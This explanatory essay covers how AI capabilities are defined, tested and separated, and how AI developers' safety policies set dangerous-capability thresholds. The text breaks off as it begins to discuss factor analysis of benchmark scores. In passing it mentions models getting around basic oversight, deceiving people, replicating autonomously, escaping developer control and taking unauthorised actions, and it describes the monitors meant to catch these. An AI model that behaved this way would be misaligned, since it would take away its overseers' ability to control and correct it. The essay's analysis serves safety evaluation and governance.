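# Where One AI Capability Ends and Another Begins

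## What does it mean for a model to have a capability, and when are two capabilities different?

A capability of an AI model is something the model can do, such as translating a letter or finding a security hole in a website. Developers, regulators and researchers usually treat capabilities as separate items. They test a model for hacking and for biology and report a result for each, or they try to delete one skill and keep the rest. This work depends on some view of what it takes for a model to have a capability and what makes two capabilities different.

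A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in a sequence of tokens (short chunks of text) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. Software then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the network predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a person or program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A prompt is the text a user or tester gives the model. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.

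### Succeeding when it "tries"

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, show that seeing a model do X is not enough to establish that it can do X. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random could get any arithmetic problem right by luck, but nobody would say it can do arithmetic, so success has to be reliable. A capable model can still fail, because the prompt was confusing or because training has taught it to refuse. And a model can get the right answer for an irrelevant reason. If it is told to output 57 whatever the question and then asked for 23 + 34, its answer is correct but isn't evidence that it can add.

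Harding and Sharadin's solution adapts an old idea about human abilities. In the simple version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out, a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. To define when a model can do X, Harding and Sharadin first fix a way of testing X. The model can then do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions (a prompt format, sampling settings, surrounding software), its output reliably succeeds at X across the test questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that the model was aiming at X.

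The explanation clause serves the same purpose as "trying" without requiring the model to have a will. Harding and Sharadin turn it into a behavioural test. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to X and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant to X. With addition, replacing 23 by 24 should change the answer, but rewording "what is 23 + 34?" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The model instructed to output 57 fails because it would also output 57 for 24 + 34. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 also fails, even if it happens to output 57, because rewording the question would probably change its answer. A wrong answer can still be an attempt if it changes with the numbers but not with the wording.

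To evaluate a model this way, a tester runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the answers that were not attempts, and scores the rest. If the tester discards almost all the answers, the remaining successes are weak evidence. Researchers were doing something similar before anyone wrote the definition down. Harding and Sharadin cite work from 2019 on BERT, an early language model that scored highly at judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied mostly on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When the researchers wrote items on which these rules gave wrong answers, its performance dropped.

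*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies problems by the probability that the model solves them. Problems above a lower bound δ count as within the model's capability, those below a vanishingly small ε count as out of reach, and the model may solve those in between by a lucky guess. Where to set δ is a choice. Harding and Sharadin note that for a harmful capability such as producing hate speech, one success in any situation may be enough to worry about.

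The analysis is mainly useful for separating what a model can do from what it normally does. On Harding and Sharadin's account, RLHF mostly changes how often a model attempts harmful things, while its success rate when it does attempt them stays about the same. That is why a clever prompt can bring the behaviour back. *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) gives a small example of the same gap. Three models produced non-causal content, such as a supernatural solution to a problem, in 80 to 87 per cent of trials that explicitly requested it. This was an exploratory check with 30 trials per model, so it shows little more than that the models had the ability.

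### The red sweets objection

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Keith Lehrer, who in 1968 imagined someone with a pathological aversion to small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. If this person chose to take one, he would take it, but he can't bring himself to choose to. The conditional is true, yet it seems wrong to say that he is able to take the sweet.

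Harding and Sharadin raise the machine version of this problem themselves. Suppose RLHF worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true, but most people would say the training had removed the ability. They reply with an amendment that Mandelkern and colleagues proposed for human abilities in 2017: an agent can do A if some action is *practically available* to it such that, if it tried that action, it would do A. Lehrer's sweet-hater has no such action available, so he lacks the ability.

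Not all philosophers accept the repair. Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that Lehrer's objection still defeats the amended version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that "practically available" already sounds like a claim about ability, and that Mandelkern and colleagues do not explain it in other terms.

This gap is easier to fill for a text-only model than for a person. Harding and Sharadin suggest that an action is available to the extent that the model, in the given conditions, is likely to output text that counts as performing it. A tester can estimate that probability. The drawback is that ability then comes in degrees and depends on which conditions one allows. A model that never attempts hate speech under any prompt may do so after a little fine-tuning, and Harding and Sharadin treat such easy recovery as indirect evidence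 that the original model already had the ability. The objection therefore matters little as long as some prompt still gets the model to make an attempt, but it matters much more for methods that aim to remove a capability completely.

### One capability, many tests

To apply the conditional analysis, someone must first choose how to test X. That choice of test questions and success conditions is an *operationalisation*, and even a trivial capability can be operationalised in a great many ways.

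Testing whether a model can add two positive two-digit numbers involves several choices. The tester could draw at random from the 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers or use only pairs that involve carrying. The tester could present each pair as a bare sum or a story about apples, in numerals or words, and ask for a multiple-choice or open answer. Success might mean matching the correct sum exactly, or coming close enough for some practical purpose. Harding and Sharadin even allow success conditions on the network's internal activity, such as requiring that it represent a particular property of the input. All of these are tests of two-digit addition, but a model could pass some and fail others. In that case, either the tests measure one capability badly or they measure two different capabilities.

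In psychology, a test's *construct validity* is the degree to which its score is evidence about what the tester cares about. Three parts of it matter here. A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same capability. For example, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if several mathematics benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should show some convergence. A test has *divergent validity* (most authors say "discriminant") if it agrees less well with tests of different capabilities. It has *ecological validity* if it resembles the conditions in which people will use the model. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a school mathematics competition as an example of a test that lacks ecological validity. The competition bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that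 make the arithmetic easy, and a model's score there would not predict how well it copes with larger numbers.

Benchmark builders often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 61.2 per cent of the articles, what was measured was defined as a composite of several abilities, which makes it unclear what a single score measures.

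Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran the convergent and divergent checks on 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Two "reasoning" benchmarks often agreed no better than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. Summarisation was the only capability label that was distinct from the others. In a further analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format (multiple choice, exact match, or grading by another model) predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with regression weights of 0.275 and 0.138. These results suggest that benchmark names are a poor guide to the boundaries between capabilities.

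These checks are also somewhat circular, because to say that two tests *should* agree, one must already have decided that they test the same capability. Schlangen (2019), in *Language Tasks and Language Games*, found the same circularity in how researchers justify new test tasks. They usually argue that doing well at a task requires certain capabilities, that competent language users have those capabilities too, and that progress on the task is therefore progress on language in general. For this to work, the capabilities in the task must be *separable*, so that a system can master them without damaging the rest. Ideally the task is also *exhaustive*, meaning that it tests every aspect of each capability, so that a solution carries over to any other task that needs it. Otherwise, researchers have only measured the capability "as required by" that one task. Schlangen concludes that it is hard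 to justify any task without assuming, at least tacitly, some division of competence into parts.

### Five ways to divide what a model can do

People who work with models use at least five ways of telling capabilities apart, often without saying which. One example can illustrate them all. A payroll program crashes whenever it calculates the next birthday of an employee born on 29 February. A model reads the error report, traces the crash to a function that adds a year to a date, fixes it and runs the program's tests. Which capability did the model use, and what else would count as the same one?

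**By task**, the capability is fixing bugs. The input is a broken program with a report of the fault, and success means that the program now works. Fixing a video game is the same capability, but writing a payroll program from scratch is a different one. Capabilities can also be defined much more narrowly. Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering*, treat "recognise pedestrians in wheelchairs" as a capability, and by that standard "fix date bugs" would qualify. They also tested the idea on 100 models that judged whether product reviews were positive. Scores on eight narrow slices of the test data, such as reviews containing negation, helped to predict accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of product in five cases out of ten. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) sets a lower limit on slicing by defining a capability as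 a stable pattern over a group of similar items, because a single failure may be due to ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer.

**By tool or interface**, the capability is operating a terminal, or a code editor. Searching a server's logs through the same terminal now counts as the same capability as fixing the bug. Fixing the same bug in a function pasted into a chat window would be a different capability, even if the repair were identical. Software designers sometimes go further and call the tool itself a capability. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) uses "invocable capability" to mean a small, self-contained unit of functionality, with a structured interface, that an AI agent can run reliably without human help. "Run the tests" would be one. Harding and Sharadin, by contrast, count the scaffold (the software around a model that supplies tools and instructions)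 among the background conditions, a choice they regard as largely a matter of convention.

**By domain**, the capability is software engineering, which also includes designing a database and explaining how a compiler works. Domains are based on subject matter, so they can overlap. The payroll program also belongs to accountancy. If the same date function had crashed in a program for analysing DNA, a biologist might classify the repair as biology, and if an attacker could trigger the crash on purpose, the repair would belong to computer security.

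**By underlying ability**, the fix divides into reading code, keeping track of values, reasoning about dates and planning the repair. It may now have more in common with working out why a car won't start than with designing a web page. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) give a full list of such abilities, with 14 domains and 91 subskills in three layers, from perception, attention and memory up to planning and moral reasoning. They take the list from the study of human cognition and state that the domains are not mutually exclusive, and that building the taxonomy did not validate the dependencies it proposes.

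To divide test performance into separate abilities, a tester needs a rule for how those abilities combine into a score. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) give the example of 3 + 4 − 1, which takes both addition and subtraction. In one standard model from educational testing, someone with all the required skills answers correctly unless they slip, which happens with probability s, and someone who lacks at least one of the skills answers correctly only by guessing, with probability g. A variant for problems that can be solved in several ways requires only one of the skills. The same answers can therefore imply different abilities, depending on which rule the tester assumes.

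Experiments can also separate the parts of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) measures success at a task three times: with no help, with the correct results of its prerequisite steps, and with false results. For the payroll bug, a tester would tell the model which function is at fault. If its success rate then rises sharply, the weak point was finding the bug, and "bug fixing" was a label for at least two abilities.

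If we define capabilities **by network component**, bug fixing belongs to the same capability as anything else that depends on the same part of the network, even tasks that don't resemble it. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that capabilities correspond to directions in a network's internal activity. They record the activity of two versions of a model, one with a skill and one where it is weak or absent, and average the difference. They then translate the result to fit another model and add it to that model's activity as it runs. Adding a mathematics direction from a 4-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on a set of mathematics questions from 61.1 to 71.3 per cent, compared with 67.8 per cent for the larger model after ordinary further training. They did not look for a bug-fixing direction, and their gains depended on what the larger model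 had already learned in pretraining.

### Three tests of a boundary

The five divisions put the payroll fix in five different groups. We can't choose between them based on usage alone, but we might be able to with measurements. A boundary between capabilities A and B is real to the extent that scores on A don't predict scores on B, training on A doesn't change B, and removing A leaves B intact.

Write *a* and *b* for a model's scores on a test of A and a test of B.

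- **Prediction:** P = r², where r is the correlation between *a* and *b* across many models.
- **Training:** T = (*b* after training on A − *b* before) ÷ (*a* after − *a* before).
- **Removal:** R = (*b* before removing A − *b* after) ÷ (*a* before − *a* after).

T and R are both zero for a perfect boundary. Suppose, using invented figures, that training on bug fixing raises a model's bug-fixing score from 40 to 60 and its score at writing software tests from 50 to 55. Then T = 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25. If a removal method later cuts bug fixing from 60 to 10 and test writing from 55 to 30, then R = 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. T is negative when training on A harms B, and R is negative when removing A improves B. Negative values also count against the boundary.

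P, T and R can disagree, because P compares different models while T and R come from changing one model. Larger models with more training data tend to be better at nearly everything, so two skills can improve together across models even if they are unrelated within each model. P is then high while T and R are close to zero. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for this general ability, so their failure to separate knowledge from reasoning does not show that training one would improve the other. P can also be low when both skills use the same mechanisms. For example, if every model in the sample scores about 95 per cent on A, P will be low because those scores vary too little to predict B.

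T and R can differ because adding to a skill and removing it are different operations. Suppose bug fixing and test writing both rely on the same ability to read code, and the model already reads code very well. More practice at bug fixing may then teach it only things specific to bugs, which would make T small. A removal method that damages code reading will severely impair both skills, so R will be large. Swapping A and B can also change R completely, because somebody who can't add can't do long multiplication, but somebody who forgets long multiplication can still add. Swapping them can change T too, but never P.

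All three also inherit any flaws in the tests behind *a* and *b*. If both tests are multiple choice, part of what they share is that format. The conditional analysis also requires that the scores reflect attempts. A model that has learned to refuse requests to fix bugs will score zero on bug fixing and as well as ever on everything else. R will then be exactly zero, which would indicate a perfect boundary even though the model can still fix bugs.

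## How do AI companies' safety policies divide dangerous capabilities?

Large AI developers publish policies that state how capable a model may become before they have to protect it, and the public, more strictly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, and the policies have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

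The policies mostly divide capabilities by domain, such as biological weapons, hacking or AI research. Within each domain, a company sets one or more *capability thresholds*, levels at which it promises stronger safeguards or a fuller assessment. Where a threshold lies depends on who the model would be helping, how much, and what could go wrong as a result, so readers can infer fairly little about it from the domain name.

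### From a domain to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the procedure in the most detail. OpenAI first chooses domains, and it tracks one only if the risk meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. A realistic threat must reach that level of severity. People must not have been able to cause the same harm with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three domains that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The criteria don't require these domains to rest on different abilities.

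OpenAI describes two thresholds in words for each domain: "High", where a model significantly increases an existing risk, and "Critical", where it creates a new kind of threat. A model is High in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training who want to create a known biological or chemical threat.

Nobody can test that directly, so a company has to find a proxy. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI hypothesizes that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of hands-on laboratory skill. It therefore tests whether the model can work out why an experiment went wrong. OpenAI bases each test's "indicative threshold" on how well human experts do.

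| Test of laboratory skill | Indicative threshold (%) | Astra's score (%) | Score with refusals counted as successes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31 | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 54 | 41.36 | 45.37 |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80 | 63.33 | 90.00 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4 | 48.44 | 63.46 |

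The last column deals with models that can do something but won't. Under Harding and Sharadin's analysis, the tester would discard refusals because they are not attempts, whereas OpenAI counts them as successes to get an upper bound. On the tacit-knowledge test, both methods put the model above the threshold. The raw score, which counts refusals as failures, is well below the threshold, and OpenAI's adjusted score is well above it. These scores correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals out of 60, so discarding the refusals gives 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is also above the threshold.

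After the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that OpenAI needs more evidence, such as a laboratory study with human participants. Astra exceeded three of the four indicative thresholds. OpenAI treated it as High "precautionarily", but noted that two of those three tests may be so easy that they don't distinguish between recent models.

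The level determines the required safeguards. A model rated High in biology needs security controls and protections against misuse before release. A model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development, and under the framework OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works in much the same way. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before it reaches the level of concern. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to that level. If they decide that it is still a long way off and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. That is sensible if the test was a poor proxy, but it also means that the score alone never determines whether a model has reached the level of concern.

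### Where each company draws the line

Anthropic's current policy is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026. Google's current framework is version 3.1, from April 2026, and OpenAI's is version 2, from April 2025. Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels" and has lower "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but not severe.

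| Threshold | Who uses the model | What the model must be able to do | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significantly help them make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | None stated |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | Stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 |
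| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give meaningful help in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear uplift, level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Help enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
| Google, cyber uplift, level 1 | Not specified | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |
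| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Possibly nobody beyond the person who sets the goal | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks on such systems | None stated |

All three companies have a biology threshold, but they could easily disagree about the same model. OpenAI's threshold depends on how much the model helps a novice. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons depends on which human experts the model can replace. Google's depends on expected harm, and its tracked and critical levels in this domain differ only in the amount of harm. Google could therefore place two models that give attackers identical help at different levels if, say, better vaccines became available between their releases.

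The companies also divide capabilities by underlying ability when a domain would miss the risk. Google has a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness", meaning a model's ability to find out about its own deployment and get around basic oversight. Those skills could help a model in any subject. Google also accepts that assessing any of its domains involves testing cross-cutting capabilities such as reasoning and tool use.

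In 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into AI self-improvement, long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions without human direction) and autonomous replication (surviving, spreading and acquiring resources). Its reasons were that self-improvement poses a separate risk and that OpenAI measures it with separate tests. Those are good reasons to list the capabilities separately in a policy, but they don't show that a model could become good at one without becoming good at the others.

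Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, depends partly on how the AI is used. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act alone and deceive people. A model could therefore cross the threshold without becoming more capable, if a company gave it access to more sensitive assets. Anthropic accordingly labels its list "capability or usage" thresholds.

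A company's view of harm also affects which capabilities it leaves out. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because it did not fit the company's criteria for severe harm, while Google has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, which had been under "active assessment" but was never a formal category. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 of the policy removed references to cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks, without explanation.

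Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes rather than capabilities. These outcomes included the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network and the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. The framework then described threat scenarios that would lead to each outcome. A model reached the critical level if it would *uniquely* enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios, so whether it qualified depended partly on what other tools people already had. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its own five criteria.

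Legislators have set their own categories. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or escape from the control of its developer or user. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers define the measurable levels within each risk themselves.

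These lists don't match the companies' own, so a developer may have to sort the same model twice. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. The new document has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework.

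### Automated AI research, from a task to a rate

All three companies have thresholds for AI that does AI research, partly because such AI could speed up the development of every other dangerous capability. Anthropic added its threshold in October 2024, for systems that can significantly advance AI development, and has reworded it four times since.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic defined the upper one, AI R&D-5, by an effect rather than a task or job. A model would reach it if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms.

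The lower level became hard to use within a year. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced both levels with a single threshold, based on the upper one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

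METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its case on automated research. The report cited a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and had found in earlier research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

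The current wording, from July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is still based on a task. Models must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible and that the trend, if it continued, would lead to still faster progress.

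"Twice the rate" here means two years of progress in one year. Progress multiplies, so if effective scale normally grows by a factor of *g* in a year, it grows by *g*² at the doubled rate. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so *g* = 3 × 3 = 9, and growth at the doubled rate is 9² = 81. If AI doubled only the rate of algorithmic progress, efficiency would grow ninefold while computing power still grew threefold, for total growth of 27. Since 27 = 9^1.5, that is only one and a half times the normal rate, which does not meet the threshold. To reach 81 with computing power still growing threefold, the rate of algorithmic progress would have to triple.

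The July revision also covers the case where AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. If other sources of progress slowed down, the yearly factor might fall from 9 to 3 without AI, and AI tools might bring it back up to 9. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but an outside observer would see no change. Anthropic decided that this does not count, because the trend could continue without speeding up. The same model doing the same work would count if nothing else had slowed down.

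A company can draw the line by the tasks a model can do or by the effect it has. A tester can check for a task by setting it, but an effect depends on the model as well as the number of researchers, the supply of chips and how the company organises its work. Google has one critical level of each type. Its "automation" level applies to a model that could do all the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. Its "acceleration" level applies to a model that *has been used* to make AI progress substantially faster than it was historically. Google recommends weaker security for acceleration than for automation, partly because it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, so a thief who took only the model would get less.

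If capability is defined in terms of successful attempts, a copy of that model would have the same capabilities in the hands of someone with no laboratory, but it wouldn't accelerate anything. An effect threshold therefore depends only partly on what the model can do. However, it can cover a speed-up from automating many small research tasks, none of which would look alarming as a test, and it doesn't become obsolete when models get full marks on a benchmark.

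Effects also arrive late. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a "leading indicator", a research agent better than any human scientist, and a "lagging indicator", several months in which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic deals with the delay by counting expected as well as observed acceleration, and this mattered a great deal in November 2026.

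On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

The other was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), its central estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. The central estimate is right on Anthropic's threshold, and the interval extends well to either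 side. Readers can do little to narrow the interval because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic had written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's findings as showing that it already had. (She works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, basing this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. The policy's wording allows the company to declare the threshold met without saying that any existing model has the capability.

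### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI's summer 2026 decision about hacking is a good test of the more conventional kind of threshold. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

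On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model meets this level.

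Astra's benchmark scores were high but hard to interpret. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in the browser component V8 into attacks, Astra scored 100 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and used that one instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI also retired two older hacking tests because models were already scoring near the maximum.

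The strongest evidence came from trials without a fixed answer. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find a way to break in. They supervised the trial for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra, which could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate trial, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system in under 12 hours.

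Irregular, an outside security company, reported less clear-cut results. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

Whether this counts as "many" hardened critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's own trials involved a browser and an operating system, and Irregular's results suggest that the best-defended targets still resisted attack. But a tester who waited for successes against dozens of such systems would probably not get them until long after the model had become dangerous. Calling Astra Critical looks like the right decision if the purpose is to trigger safeguards in time, though the label is less useful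 as a measure of exactly what Astra can do.

The designation led OpenAI to prepare safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself, since a model this good at hacking could do damage either way. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, initially limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and added monitors that can stop a task. It also warned that the monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including work that "does not appear directly related to cybersecurity", which suggests that the monitors may not reliably separate cybersecurity from other work either.

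In the same assessment, OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. A single general ability could put one model at three different levels, because the three scales share only their labels. The Critical level for hacking might, for example, demand less of a model than the High level for self-improvement. The different ratings therefore don't show that hacking, biology and AI research are separate capabilities.

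### Why thresholds are hard to apply, and why companies keep them

Anthropic has been fairly open about its difficulties with tests and thresholds. Its first policy named tests in advance. By October 2024 it had concluded that such tests could miss new risks or be triggered too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It had also planned to leave a safety margin, so that a model six times larger in effective scale would still be below the threshold, but found that evaluation science was not mature enough to determine how big the margin should be. In March 2025 it gave up on preparing tests one safety level ahead, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". By July 2026 it was saying that the onset of dramatic self-improvement had "proven difficult to operationalize".

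Anthropic responded in version 3 of its policy by saying that developers should make a strong case that the risk is low. The policy no longer lists the tests for whether a model has crossed a threshold, or the exact controls that must follow. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a strong case.

Williams and Freund also explain that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean expensive safeguards or even a pause in development. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting the policy, and the rewrite also removed the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund came to view the new version more favourably because they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that nobody will keep. Their remaining objections include the loss of the commitment to write an "affirmative case"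 about risks at AI R&D-4, which disappeared along with that level. They also object that Anthropic still largely sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and chooses what to redact, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances.

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's approach covers only dangers that someone has already named and knows how to measure. A model might do serious harm in a way that fits no category or combines several. OpenAI partly addresses this with its "research categories", which cover capabilities that do not yet meet all five criteria. Some of these already affect the safeguards for tracked domains.

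Even so, dividing capabilities by domain is useful in practice, partly because threats differ by domain. Someone trying to make a pathogen must complete a particular sequence of steps, and a company that knows which step stops most people can test whether a model helps with it. OpenAI tests models on laboratory questions because its advisers thought troubleshooting was such a step. A test of general reasoning might predict a model's score on those questions, but it would not show which step the model had made easier.

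The categories also follow divisions in expertise. OpenAI's biology tests needed virologists to write questions and working scientists to supply unpublished data, while its browser trial needed people who could recognise that a build lacked certain protections. The relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is classified, so OpenAI says it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. This is one reason it made nuclear and radiological capabilities a research category.

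Safeguards also differ by domain. OpenAI believes a biological attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of protection and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow people down. For hacking, it assesses whole operations and campaigns, because a user could spread harmless-looking steps across several accounts. Google recommends a lower level of security for models that are good at cyberattacks than for models that can automate AI research, because automated defence could offset some of the harm from a stolen cyberattack model. With a single threshold for general ability, companies would have to either apply the strictest of these measures to everything or work out which ones each model needed, which would again mean assessing it by domain.

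## Can test scores show how many capabilities there are?

OpenAI's ratings of Astra could not settle whether hacking, biology and AI research are separate capabilities. Another approach is to look at how well scores on many tests predict one another, regardless of what the tests are called.

Psychologists have looked for the abilities behind people's test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single "general intelligence", or *g*, contributed to all the scores. Since 2023, several groups have applied the same methods to language models and found between one and eight factors. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests and models they included, and how they decided how many factors to count.

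### From a table of scores to a factor

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then calculates the correlation *r* between every pair of columns. If the two sets of scores are plotted against each other, *r* is 1 when the points lie exactly on a line that slopes up, −1 when they lie exactly on a line that slopes down, and 0 when the scores have no linear relationship. Squaring *r* gives the prediction measure P.

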